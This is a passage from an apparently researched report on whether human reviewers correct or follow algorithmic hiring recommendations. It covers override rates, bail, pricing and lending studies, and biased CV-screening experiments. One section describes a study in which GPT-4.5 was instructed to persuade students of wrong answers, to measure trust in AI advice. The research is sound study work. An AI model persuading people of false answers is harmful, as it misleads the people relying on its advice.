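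The model shows how blame could affect managers' decisions, but it doesn't measure how much blame they expect. The closest field evidence that McLaughlin and Spiess cite comes from outside hiring. Albright found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

### Seeing the tool fail

In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", in which people rely on an algorithm too much. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI.

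A set of experiments with language models helps reconcile the two findings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked students 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In most of the experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. The adviser built up a good or bad record over the first four discussions, and the researchers then measured whether it could change the student's mind on the fifth.

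In the third experiment, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had learned the right answer after each earlier discussion and others hadn't:

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students who got feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
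| Students who got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who got feedback lost trust in a bad adviser, much as the older research would predict, but without feedback the model's record made no significant difference. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to grow as the model proved accurate, but in their first two experiments trust started high and fell only when students learned of the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, students also relied on the language model more than on human advisers (83% against 65%), the reverse of what Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found with recruiters.

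Algorithm aversion therefore still seems to exist, but only when people see the algorithm's errors, and even then it is incomplete. In the first experiment, after giving four wrong answers in a row, the model still persuaded 61% of students on the last question, which was one they were unsure about. Shaw and Nave likewise found that incentives and feedback didn't stop faulty advice from lowering people's accuracy.

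Recruiters reading applications are in a very different situation from students discussing puzzles, and a hiring tool isn't normally instructed to mislead. Format also mattered in the third experiment, where conversation persuaded 42% of students overall and a one-line message giving the model's answer persuaded only 17%. A hiring tool that gives only a score is more like the one-line message. One that writes a fluent paragraph about each candidate, or answers a recruiter's questions, may be harder to resist.

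Hiring managers get very little of the feedback that made students more careful, since new employees take months to prove themselves and, because of the selective outcomes problem, managers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. If a manager does lose faith in the tool, it will probably be because someone it recommended turned out badly. That would give her a reason to doubt its high scores and make more downward overrides, but no reason to doubt its low scores and rescue the candidates who received them.

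### Trusting one's own judgement

People are harder to persuade when they already feel sure, as Jones and colleagues found in their first two experiments. A hiring game in McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, fits this finding. Participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms. They did best with one designed on the assumption that advice would sway them only when they were uncertain.

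Relying on the tool only when in doubt is sensible if people know when they are likely to be wrong, but often they don't. The students in the first experiment got 49% of the initial questions right, about the same as guessing. Students in the second did equally badly but rated their confidence at 64% on average. Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so these results exaggerate the problem, but recruiters can be overconfident too. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their tool was right more than 99% of the time, and they still overruled it on about 15% of applications, wrongly in every case.

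The perfect tool raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points among recruiters with less human resources experience, but by only 11 among those with more. The experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more from the tool that was 75% accurate, so relying on their own judgment probably helped them when the tool was often wrong and made them less accurate when it wasn't.

Dell'Acqua's model implies that distrusting a tool improves decisions, because a sceptical recruiter makes more effort. But Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this holds only if effort produces the right answer, so it doesn't apply to recruiters who are overconfident and less accurate than the tool.

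An interview could improve or worsen a manager's judgment, because it gives her private information but may also give her a strong impression that has little to do with the job. None of these experiments included an interview, so they can't separate the two effects. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who appeared to hire against a job test ended up with worse hires, which is at least consistent with overconfidence.

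### Seconds per file

Heavy workloads should make all of this worse, since a hurried reviewer has less chance to form her own view. The best available timing comes from Dell'Acqua, whose recruiters spent about 20 seconds per application without AI and 30 with the weaker tool. At those speeds, reading the 700 rejected applications in the earlier example would take almost four or six hours. But those recruiters were judging short profiles on a single skill. At the five minutes per application in the ICO's example, reading all 700 would take 58 hours.

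Dell'Acqua's recruiters had time to read more than they did. They had an hour for 44 applications and a questionnaire, and at 20 seconds each the applications would take about 15 minutes. If an employer gives its managers more time, they may not use it.

Workloads at Jobindex are heavier. On average, its recruiters saw search summaries of 106 CVs for each job, opened 24 and contacted 23 people. They opened fewer than a quarter of the CVs, so they made most of their decisions from a summary. During busy periods, the company tells them to spend less time on each job. Kaya and Bogers don't report how many seconds recruiters spent on each CV.

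### What an override rate can show

The share of cases in which people depart from a tool varies widely:

| Setting | What counts as departing | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters with a perfect tool (Dell'Acqua) | Deciding against its advice | 15% |
| Recruiters with an 85% accurate tool (Dell'Acqua) | Deciding against its advice | 26% |
| Recruiters with a 75% accurate tool (Dell'Acqua) | Deciding against its advice | 47% |
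| Recruiters at a Danish job portal (Kaya and Bogers) | Ignoring the recommended list for a job | 37% |
| People solving reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | Overruling faulty AI reasoning | 20% |
| Students with feedback on a bad adviser (Jones and colleagues) | Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 79% |
| Students without that feedback (Jones and colleagues) | Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 52% |

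The Shaw and Nave figure pools more than 9,500 trials and comes from Ars Technica, as quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

These rates can't be used to rank the groups by attentiveness. Dell'Acqua's rates cover all recommendations, right and wrong, while those for the reasoning problems and the students cover only wrong ones. The Danish figure isn't strictly an override rate, because a recruiter who skips the list hasn't rejected anyone on it and may later find the same people by hand.

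Even within one experiment, the override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool was wrong. A recruiter who overruled Dell'Acqua's three tools exactly when they were wrong would have done so 0%, 15% and 25% of the time. The actual rates were well above these in every group, including the two that spent the least time reading.

A manager's override rate doesn't show whether her overrides were correct. Suppose she rejected 30 of the 300 applicants her tool had passed, and 30 of the 300 really were unsuitable. If she rejected exactly those 30, she corrected every mistake among the 300. If she chose 30 at random, she would on average have rejected three unsuitable people and 27 good ones. Her override rate is 10% in both cases. Pushing managers to disagree more often wouldn't help much, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to prevent automation bias can lead people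 to discount a tool's output too heavily.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* points out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes over-reliance difficult to study. A manager who agrees with a good tool 98% of the time may have read every file or none. An employer can check by including some recommendations known to be wrong, as Wilson and colleagues did with biased ones, and seeing whether she notices.

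## Do overrides lead to better decisions?

An employer can test a manager's attention by planting mistakes in the tool's advice, but this doesn't show whether her real overrides help. To find out, the employer would need to know how the people she hired against the tool's advice performed and how the people she passed over would have performed. Researchers have estimated this in several ways, in hiring and elsewhere. In most of their studies, overrides made decisions worse on average, although some people and some kinds of override did better than the tool.

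### Hiring against a job test

The fullest evidence from real hiring comes from Hoffman and colleagues, who studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers couldn't name the job, but it resembled data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour at work. Using the answers that best predicted performance in this kind of work, an algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

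The data from after testing began cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, which suits these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. The colours helped predict how long workers stayed. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Introducing the test lengthened stays by just over 25%, even though managers could ignore it.

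So managers with a test did better than managers without one. To see whether they would have done better still by following it more closely, the researchers counted exceptions. An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. A pool is everyone a manager was considering for jobs at one location in one month. The exception rate is

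[*y* × *G* + *r* × (*G* + *Y*)] ÷ *M*

where *y* and *r* are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and *G* and *Y* are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. *M* is the most exceptions the manager could have made, which she would reach by hiring all the reds first and then the yellows.

Suppose a manager has three posts and ten applicants, of whom five are green, three yellow and two red. At worst, she could hire both reds and one yellow. She would then pass over five greens for the yellow, and five greens and two yellows for each red, so *M* is 5 + 7 + 7 = 19.

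| Who the manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three greens | 0 | 0% |
| Two greens and a yellow | 1 × 3 = 3 | 16% |
| Two greens and a red | 1 × (3 + 3) = 6 | 32% |
| One of each colour | 1 × 4 + 1 × (4 + 2) = 10 | 53% |
| A yellow and two reds | 1 × 5 + 2 × (5 + 2) = 19 | 100% |

Dividing by *M* makes it fairer to compare managers with different applicant pools, because a manager with only green applicants can't make an exception even if she thinks little of the test.

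The average pool had 260 applicants, and the average exception rate was 22%. Hiring at random from a pool of that size, with the study's typical mix of colours and number of hires, would give a rate of about 32%, so the managers were following the test, but quite loosely.

A manager could make many exceptions because she has useful private information about applicants or because she is biased or mistaken, and the quality of her hires should differ between the two cases. In the model that Hoffman and colleagues use, a manager has private information, but she cares partly about how good a worker will be and partly about something of no value to the firm, such as a shared hobby or a trait that she wrongly thinks predicts good work. If she is unbiased, she hires a yellow applicant over a green one only when her information outweighs the difference in colour, so her exceptions raise the average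 quality of hires. If she is biased or mistaken, she also makes exceptions that lower it.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. On these figures, a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than a firm whose managers were all at the 90th.

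Managers who made many exceptions may have had unusually weak green applicants, in which case the yellows they hired should have outlasted the greens they passed over. The selective outcomes problem usually prevents this check, but some of the applicants passed over were hired from the same pool in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference too uncertain to mean much. When a red was hired first, the greens and yellows passed over stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. These later hires may not be typical of everyone the managers rejected, since the firm did eventually want them, but the result is hard to reconcile with well-informed exceptions.

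Managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some employees, 62,427 in all. Workers hired by managers with more exceptions were slightly less productive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates rule out any gain larger than about 2% of a standard deviation in output.

The main weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow, the hire counts as an exception even though she never chose to make one. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at pools with at least as many greens as hires, which accounted for 84% of hires. Restricting the sample this way makes the problem less likely, although several greens could still have refused. Discretion also was not assigned at random, so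 the managers who used it most may have differed in other ways.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to other jobs. These workers did one repetitive task alone, and the recruiters who chose them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. An interview may reveal more about a future team leader than about a data-entry clerk, and Hoffman and colleagues accept that managers' private information may be worth more in complex, skilled work. The quality of the tool matters too. This questionnaire had a record of predicting performance in the job it was used for, whereas Talenteria scored identical CVs differently in Privacy International's tests. A manager who overrules a tool like that is overruling a much less consistent one.

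### Outcomes nobody observed

The selective outcomes problem makes it hard to directly compare a person's decisions with a tool's. The tool would have selected some people whom the person rejected, and nobody knows how they would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes for bail decisions.

In one large American city, judges received a report on each defendant with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. The 62 judges in the study departed from the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

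A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than whoever set its cutoff. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred another cutoff would tie with it, so she could beat it only by making better choices about whom to release.

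It is still hard to compare judges with an algorithm because no one knows whether the defendants they detained would have committed misconduct if released. Suppose that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also release 80, including ten whom she detained and 70 whom she released, eight of whom committed misconduct. If none of those ten would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. Without further information, she could be better or worse than the algorithm. When the researchers applied the same best and worst cases to the real data, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

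They narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases, which was close to random among judges working at the same time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the method worked as follows:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants she released and the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
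4. Read off the misconduct rate there. It estimates what would have happened if the court had released the whole group, including people whom some judges detained.
5. Repeat this for other cutoffs to cover the release rates of all the judges.

The estimate relies mostly on lenient judges' results, which show how defendants behave when a judge detains hardly any of them. For all defendants together, the estimate was 14.7%.

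The people the judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, regardless of how many people were released, compared with 15.9% among those the judges released. The estimate of nearly 70% is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6.

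The results depend on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. To check whether judges were focusing more on serious crimes than on missed court dates, they also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the share was 91%.

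A hiring manager may be in a stronger position than these judges. The judges generally decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Their private information was mostly whatever else was in the report, such as the defendant's address or an officer's note about mental illness. The evidence also comes from only one city. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, found mixed results in comparisons of the two and limited evidence on when overrides help.

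### What the better judges did

The judges who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on everything the algorithm used. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't clearly predict who would do well, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

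The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the same facts the algorithm used, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always decided as predicted. The better judges did better than they would have by following their predicted decisions, so something outside the algorithm's data was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse.

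The weaker judges were more willing to detain someone who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was very informative about risk. They gave too little weight to more informative warnings in the report. They also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the arrest was almost no evidence about the people in front of them. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. A manager who has just had to dismiss a new employee may become similarly wary of the next few applicants.

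In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford to pay, and less to race. They also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. But the "better" group included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably didn't beat it.

### Restaurants, shops and loans

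Overrides also wasted good predictions in a city department that inspects restaurants (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*). An earlier draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the procedure. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then mixed their choices with restaurants that two algorithms had ranked highly, and asked the inspectors to work down the combined list.

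The restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points for violations, on a scale that gives one point for a minor fault and five for a serious risk of food-borne illness. Those that an algorithm ranked highly averaged about five points more. Yet the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked, and less than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked.

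The inspectors may have had good reasons for their overrides that the algorithms didn't account for. When the city asked, they most often mentioned distance, but an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. The researchers also found little sign that the inspectors were favouring overdue inspections, more serious violations or busier restaurants. Dislike of algorithms seems an unlikely explanation, because the city told the inspectors only that its data team had added restaurants to their lists.

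This study still has the selective outcomes problem, because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the ones they skipped may have been cleaner. If so, the gain from following the algorithms would have been smaller than it looks. The inspectors also ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them, which may not have been their best guess at where the violations were.

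An experiment can avoid the problem by randomly selecting which proposed overrides take effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this twice at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices, and managers who know their part of the fashion market can lower them. The managers may spot a trend before it appears in the data, but they have to choose the same discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different price in each.

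The first experiment covered about 32,000 products whose overrides the company expected to do relatively badly. It predicted this by comparing the expected profit margin at the algorithm's price with the margin at the manager's. Blocking these overrides for 15 days raised profit, even though sales of the products fell by 65%. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products whose prices managers had tried to change, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit.

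These are probably the cleanest results on overrides, because the overrides that took effect were chosen at random. But they cover only about two weeks, and pricing isn't much like hiring. A retailer can sell the same product at either price and compare the results, which an employer can't do with an applicant.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), retail merchants at a car-parts company could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales and worse on mature and declining ones. The merchants' knowledge may have helped more with newer products because the tool had less sales history to learn from.

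Lending offers the closest parallel to a job interview. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and makes the final decision. For each approved loan, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with the profit they calculated for the AI's. On average, the officers' terms earned less than the AI's by about 0.5% of the loan amount, but they earned more in 52% of cases.

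An officer tended to add more value when her notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or what lay behind a lawsuit. She added less when she had a personal connection to the borrower, when her approvals lagged behind her colleagues', or when she decided just before dinner. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans, so the study covers many upward overrides. It doesn't cover downward overrides that ended in refusal, because a refused loan has no profit to measure.

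In a randomised experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019) gave half of a group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the extra discretion led to a greater fall in credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts.

The lending studies cast doubt on the usual defence of human review, that complicated cases need human judgement. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment with car loans, human underwriters matched an algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on complex, risky ones. The loan officers in Chen's study also added less value when the borrower had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officers didn't know. People did better where the tool lacked information, as with growing products or little-known clients.

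Managers can have trouble telling a complicated case from one where the tool lacks information. Suppose an applicant has held eight jobs in four industries. A manager who has only the CV that the tool has already scored may judge it less accurately than the tool did. But she has a good reason to disagree with a low score if she also knows something relevant that is not on the CV, such as that three of the employers went bankrupt.

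### Do stronger tools leave people less to add?

Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters used tools of known accuracy, makes a rough answer possible for people with no private information. In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right only if the tool was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

With the 85% tool, recruiters got 11 fewer cases in 100 right than the tool alone would have, so about 18.5 of their 26 overrides must have been wrong and only 7.5 right. The same calculation works for the other tools:

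| Tool's accuracy | Overrides per 100 cases | Share of overrides that were right | Share right if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47 | About 50% | 25% |
| 85% | 26 | About 29% | 15% |
| 100% | 15 | 0% | 0% |

With either imperfect tool, the recruiters were about twice as good as chance at finding its mistakes. At that rate, their overrides neither helped nor hurt overall with the weaker tool, but they did harm with the stronger one, which left fewer mistakes to find. Managers can therefore start to make decisions worse when their employer buys a better tool, even if they are as good at spotting errors as before.

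The bail study supports the same conclusion. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same inputs as the city's simple points system. This model would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and 95% of judges did worse than it, compared with 90% who did worse than the points system. But a more sophisticated tool doesn't always predict better. In the restaurant study, an algorithm that used online reviews as well as inspection records did about as well as one that averaged each restaurant's past violations, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

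Private information is harder for a stronger tool to replace. The Chinese lender's AI used more than 20,000 variables, but what officers learned about borrowers was still associated with higher profit. Managers are likely to keep this kind of advantage until the tool gets the same information. Where software already scores interview transcripts, a manager may still have information about the team or the shift pattern that the tool lacks, but she can no longer assume that the score leaves out what the applicant told her.

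Hoffman and colleagues' test is at least a decade old, so their figures can't show how recruiters would do against current software. Recruiters may find a modern tool harder to outperform than the questionnaire if someone has checked it against job performance, but easier if nobody has, even if its explanations are more fluent.

### Restrict discretion or reserve it?

One conclusion is that employers should restrict overrides. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms like the ones they studied could limit managers' discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, and they cite later theoretical work in which the best policy is sometimes a cap on exceptions. The bail and restaurant studies and the overall result for the car-parts merchants support this view. A cap is also simple to run, because the employer doesn't have to decide which overrides are good.

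The best objection is that a cap blocks good overrides along with bad ones. Zalando gained nothing on average by blocking them all, and lost profit where it blocked the better half. An employer's cap would also block corrections of obvious mistakes, such as a tool's failure to recognise a foreign qualification. People have these cases in mind when they call an override an appeal, but none of these studies looked separately at overrides that followed a complaint from the person affected. People tended to do better where the tool lacked information, and a complaint can supply some, so such overrides may well be better than average, though this is only an inference.

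The results also depend on what the researchers chose to measure. A manager may hire an applicant rated yellow because she would make a good supervisor in three years. That choice looks mistaken when judged by how long she stays in an entry-level job. The productivity check addresses this objection only for output per hour.

The other conclusion is that employers should reserve discretion for people who use it well. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy will suit everyone, because the effect of human oversight depends on the skill of the person deciding. Judges' skill seemed to last. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted that her misconduct rate would be one percentage point further above the algorithm's, it was on average about 0.7 points further above it in the second half.

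It is hard to identify the skilled people. The judges averaged about 600 cases each and shared a single legal aim, but the researchers' estimates were still generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge did. A manager who hires six people a year would provide far less data, taking 100 years to reach 600 hires.

An employer could instead sort the overrides, as Zalando's forecast did. It might let a manager choose freely between applicants scored 71 and 69, but ask a second person to approve hiring someone scored 40 over someone scored 90. This would put the most scrutiny on the overrides that look worst. But an applicant scored 40 because the tool couldn't read her qualification would need to convince two people instead of one.

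## Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

The evidence so far is about the results of overrides, such as how long a worker stayed or whether a defendant returned to court. Employers also count on human reviewers to stop a tool from favouring one group over another. A manager who picks good workers may not do this well, because a tool can be biased across many recommendations even if none of them looks wrong by itself.

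Three large studies had different results. Online participants in the United States copied a biased tool's preferences almost exactly. Professionals in Italy and Germany mostly disregarded their tool's advice, but its bias still affected whom they chose. Recruiters in Denmark contacted a more even mix of men and women than their tool recommended.

### Equal candidates, unequal advice

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper and usher). In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded scenarios in which the participant chose the unqualified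 candidate or an error affected the recommendations, which left 1,526.

The researchers made the four qualified candidates as similar as they could. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They then signaled race through the candidates' names and their memberships in student and ethnic associations. All the candidates were men.

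The screening tool was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias. A neutral tool recommended one White and one non-White candidate. A moderately biased tool favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. A severely biased tool recommended either both White candidates or both non-White candidates. The researchers did not tell participants about the bias, and they thought the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and saved time.

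Anyone who chooses three of four qualified candidates must favour one side by two to one. The table shows how often participants favoured the White candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

| What the tool recommended | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each side | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
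| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without a tool, or with a neutral one, people chose about evenly. With a moderately biased tool, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They clearly departed from the tool only when its bias was severe, and even then they sided with it in 85% to 91% of scenarios. The study's best-known figure, that people followed biased AI up to 90% of the time, comes from severe bias in well-paid jobs. The moderate results are also worrying, and are probably a better guide to real tools.

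Dividing the non-White interview rate by the White rate gives an adverse impact ratio. With no tool, about 75% of both White and non-White candidates for the well-paid jobs got an interview, a ratio of about 1. When the tool moderately favoured White candidates, the rates were about 88% and 63%, a ratio of 0.71. With severe bias, they were 95% and 55%, a ratio of 0.58. The gap could be wider in real hiring, because the task guaranteed an interview to at least one qualified candidate from each group.

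A low opinion of the tool protected people from its bias only in some cases. Among participants who called its recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched a common stereotype, with White candidates recommended for the well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for the badly paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49 points. They may have noticed the bias only when it followed the familiar pattern, although this analysis was exploratory.

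Wilson and colleagues also tried an implicit association test, a timed word-and-picture sorting task that measures how readily people associate a race with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Participants took the test either before or after reviewing the CVs. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype.

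That result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks did affect how people treated well-paid and badly paid jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant. There was also no significant sign that the effect depended on what the tool recommended, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their decisions. Taking the test may have made people think about race in general without making them better at resisting a biased tool.

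A larger problem with the experiment is that the candidates were equally good. The recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and following it never meant passing over a stronger applicant. No single recommendation was a mistake. The bias lay only in the pattern, and each participant saw at most two examples of it. The experiment therefore shows that people don't reliably notice a pattern like this, but not that they would follow a biased tool when it recommended against an obviously better candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, though among those who had some, it made no detectable difference.

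### A warning that changed little

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany and told them about the bias. Half worked in human resources (HR) and half in banking.

The applicants for the made-up jobs were members of the public in both countries. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a lending game in which they chose how much to repay. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

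Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third the generic one. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see one applicant get two plus signs for being male and another get two minus signs for being female.

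The warning did not measurably change how often people followed the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, whether the model was fair or generic. They also rated the two models as equally fair.

Disagreeing with the models so often didn't lead the professionals to better applicants. Without AI, the people they hired completed 59 sums on average, no better than random hiring. With either model, the average was 60. Following the generic model every time would have raised it to 65, and following the fair one to 61, though the researchers may have overstated the models' accuracy because they had no separate data to test them on.

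Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women. This tendency came from the HR group, whose members had leaned towards men when asked their preferences beforehand. The fair model removed it. According to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the generic model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the longer report more cautiously describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men, and finds the reversal among male professionals.

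Without AI, German professionals favoured German applicants, while Italian professionals showed no clear preference. The generic model increased discrimination against Italian applicants, especially among the Italian professionals. The fair model did not change the German professionals' preference for German applicants. Reviewers can keep favouring one nationality when the tool's recommendations don't take nationality into account.

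People followed the tool little, but even a small influence can change a group's chances if it nearly always goes in the same direction. Suppose professionals face 100 choices between a man and a woman and would choose the woman 53 times without the tool. If the tool changes five of those 53 choices in the man's favour, women are chosen 48 times. The professionals could reasonably say that they had hardly relied on it. In fact, Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

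The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Most didn't know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. They generally put the employer's policy before their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

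These interviews suggest why the warning had so little effect. The researchers had told people that the tool might discriminate, but nobody had told them that stopping discrimination was their job. Doing so could also have cost them money in this experiment, because the generic model better predicted who would earn them a bonus. With so few interviews, this explanation is plausible but not established.

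The choices were much simpler than real hiring decisions. HR professionals don't usually hire people to add up numbers, and they couldn't apply their expertise to six facts in a table. Their near-random results suggest that they had no good basis for disagreeing with the tool about anyone. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for reviewers in this position, but many recruiters know much more about the people they consider.

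### Recruiters on real jobs

Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. The recruiters could use or skip the AI's list of 100 candidates before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The analysis covered 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, for which the recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates. That total counts a person once for each job a recruiter contacted them about.

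To measure fairness, they compared women's chance of selection with men's:

(women selected ÷ women with a CV online) ÷ (men selected ÷ men with a CV online)

Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men have CVs online and recruiters contact 1,000 of the men. A ratio of 0.8 means they contact 800 of the women. This ratio is like the adverse impact ratio, except that the women's contact rate is always the numerator, so it rises above 1 if recruiters contact women at a higher rate than men.

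| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates taken from it | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from their later searches | 0.876 |
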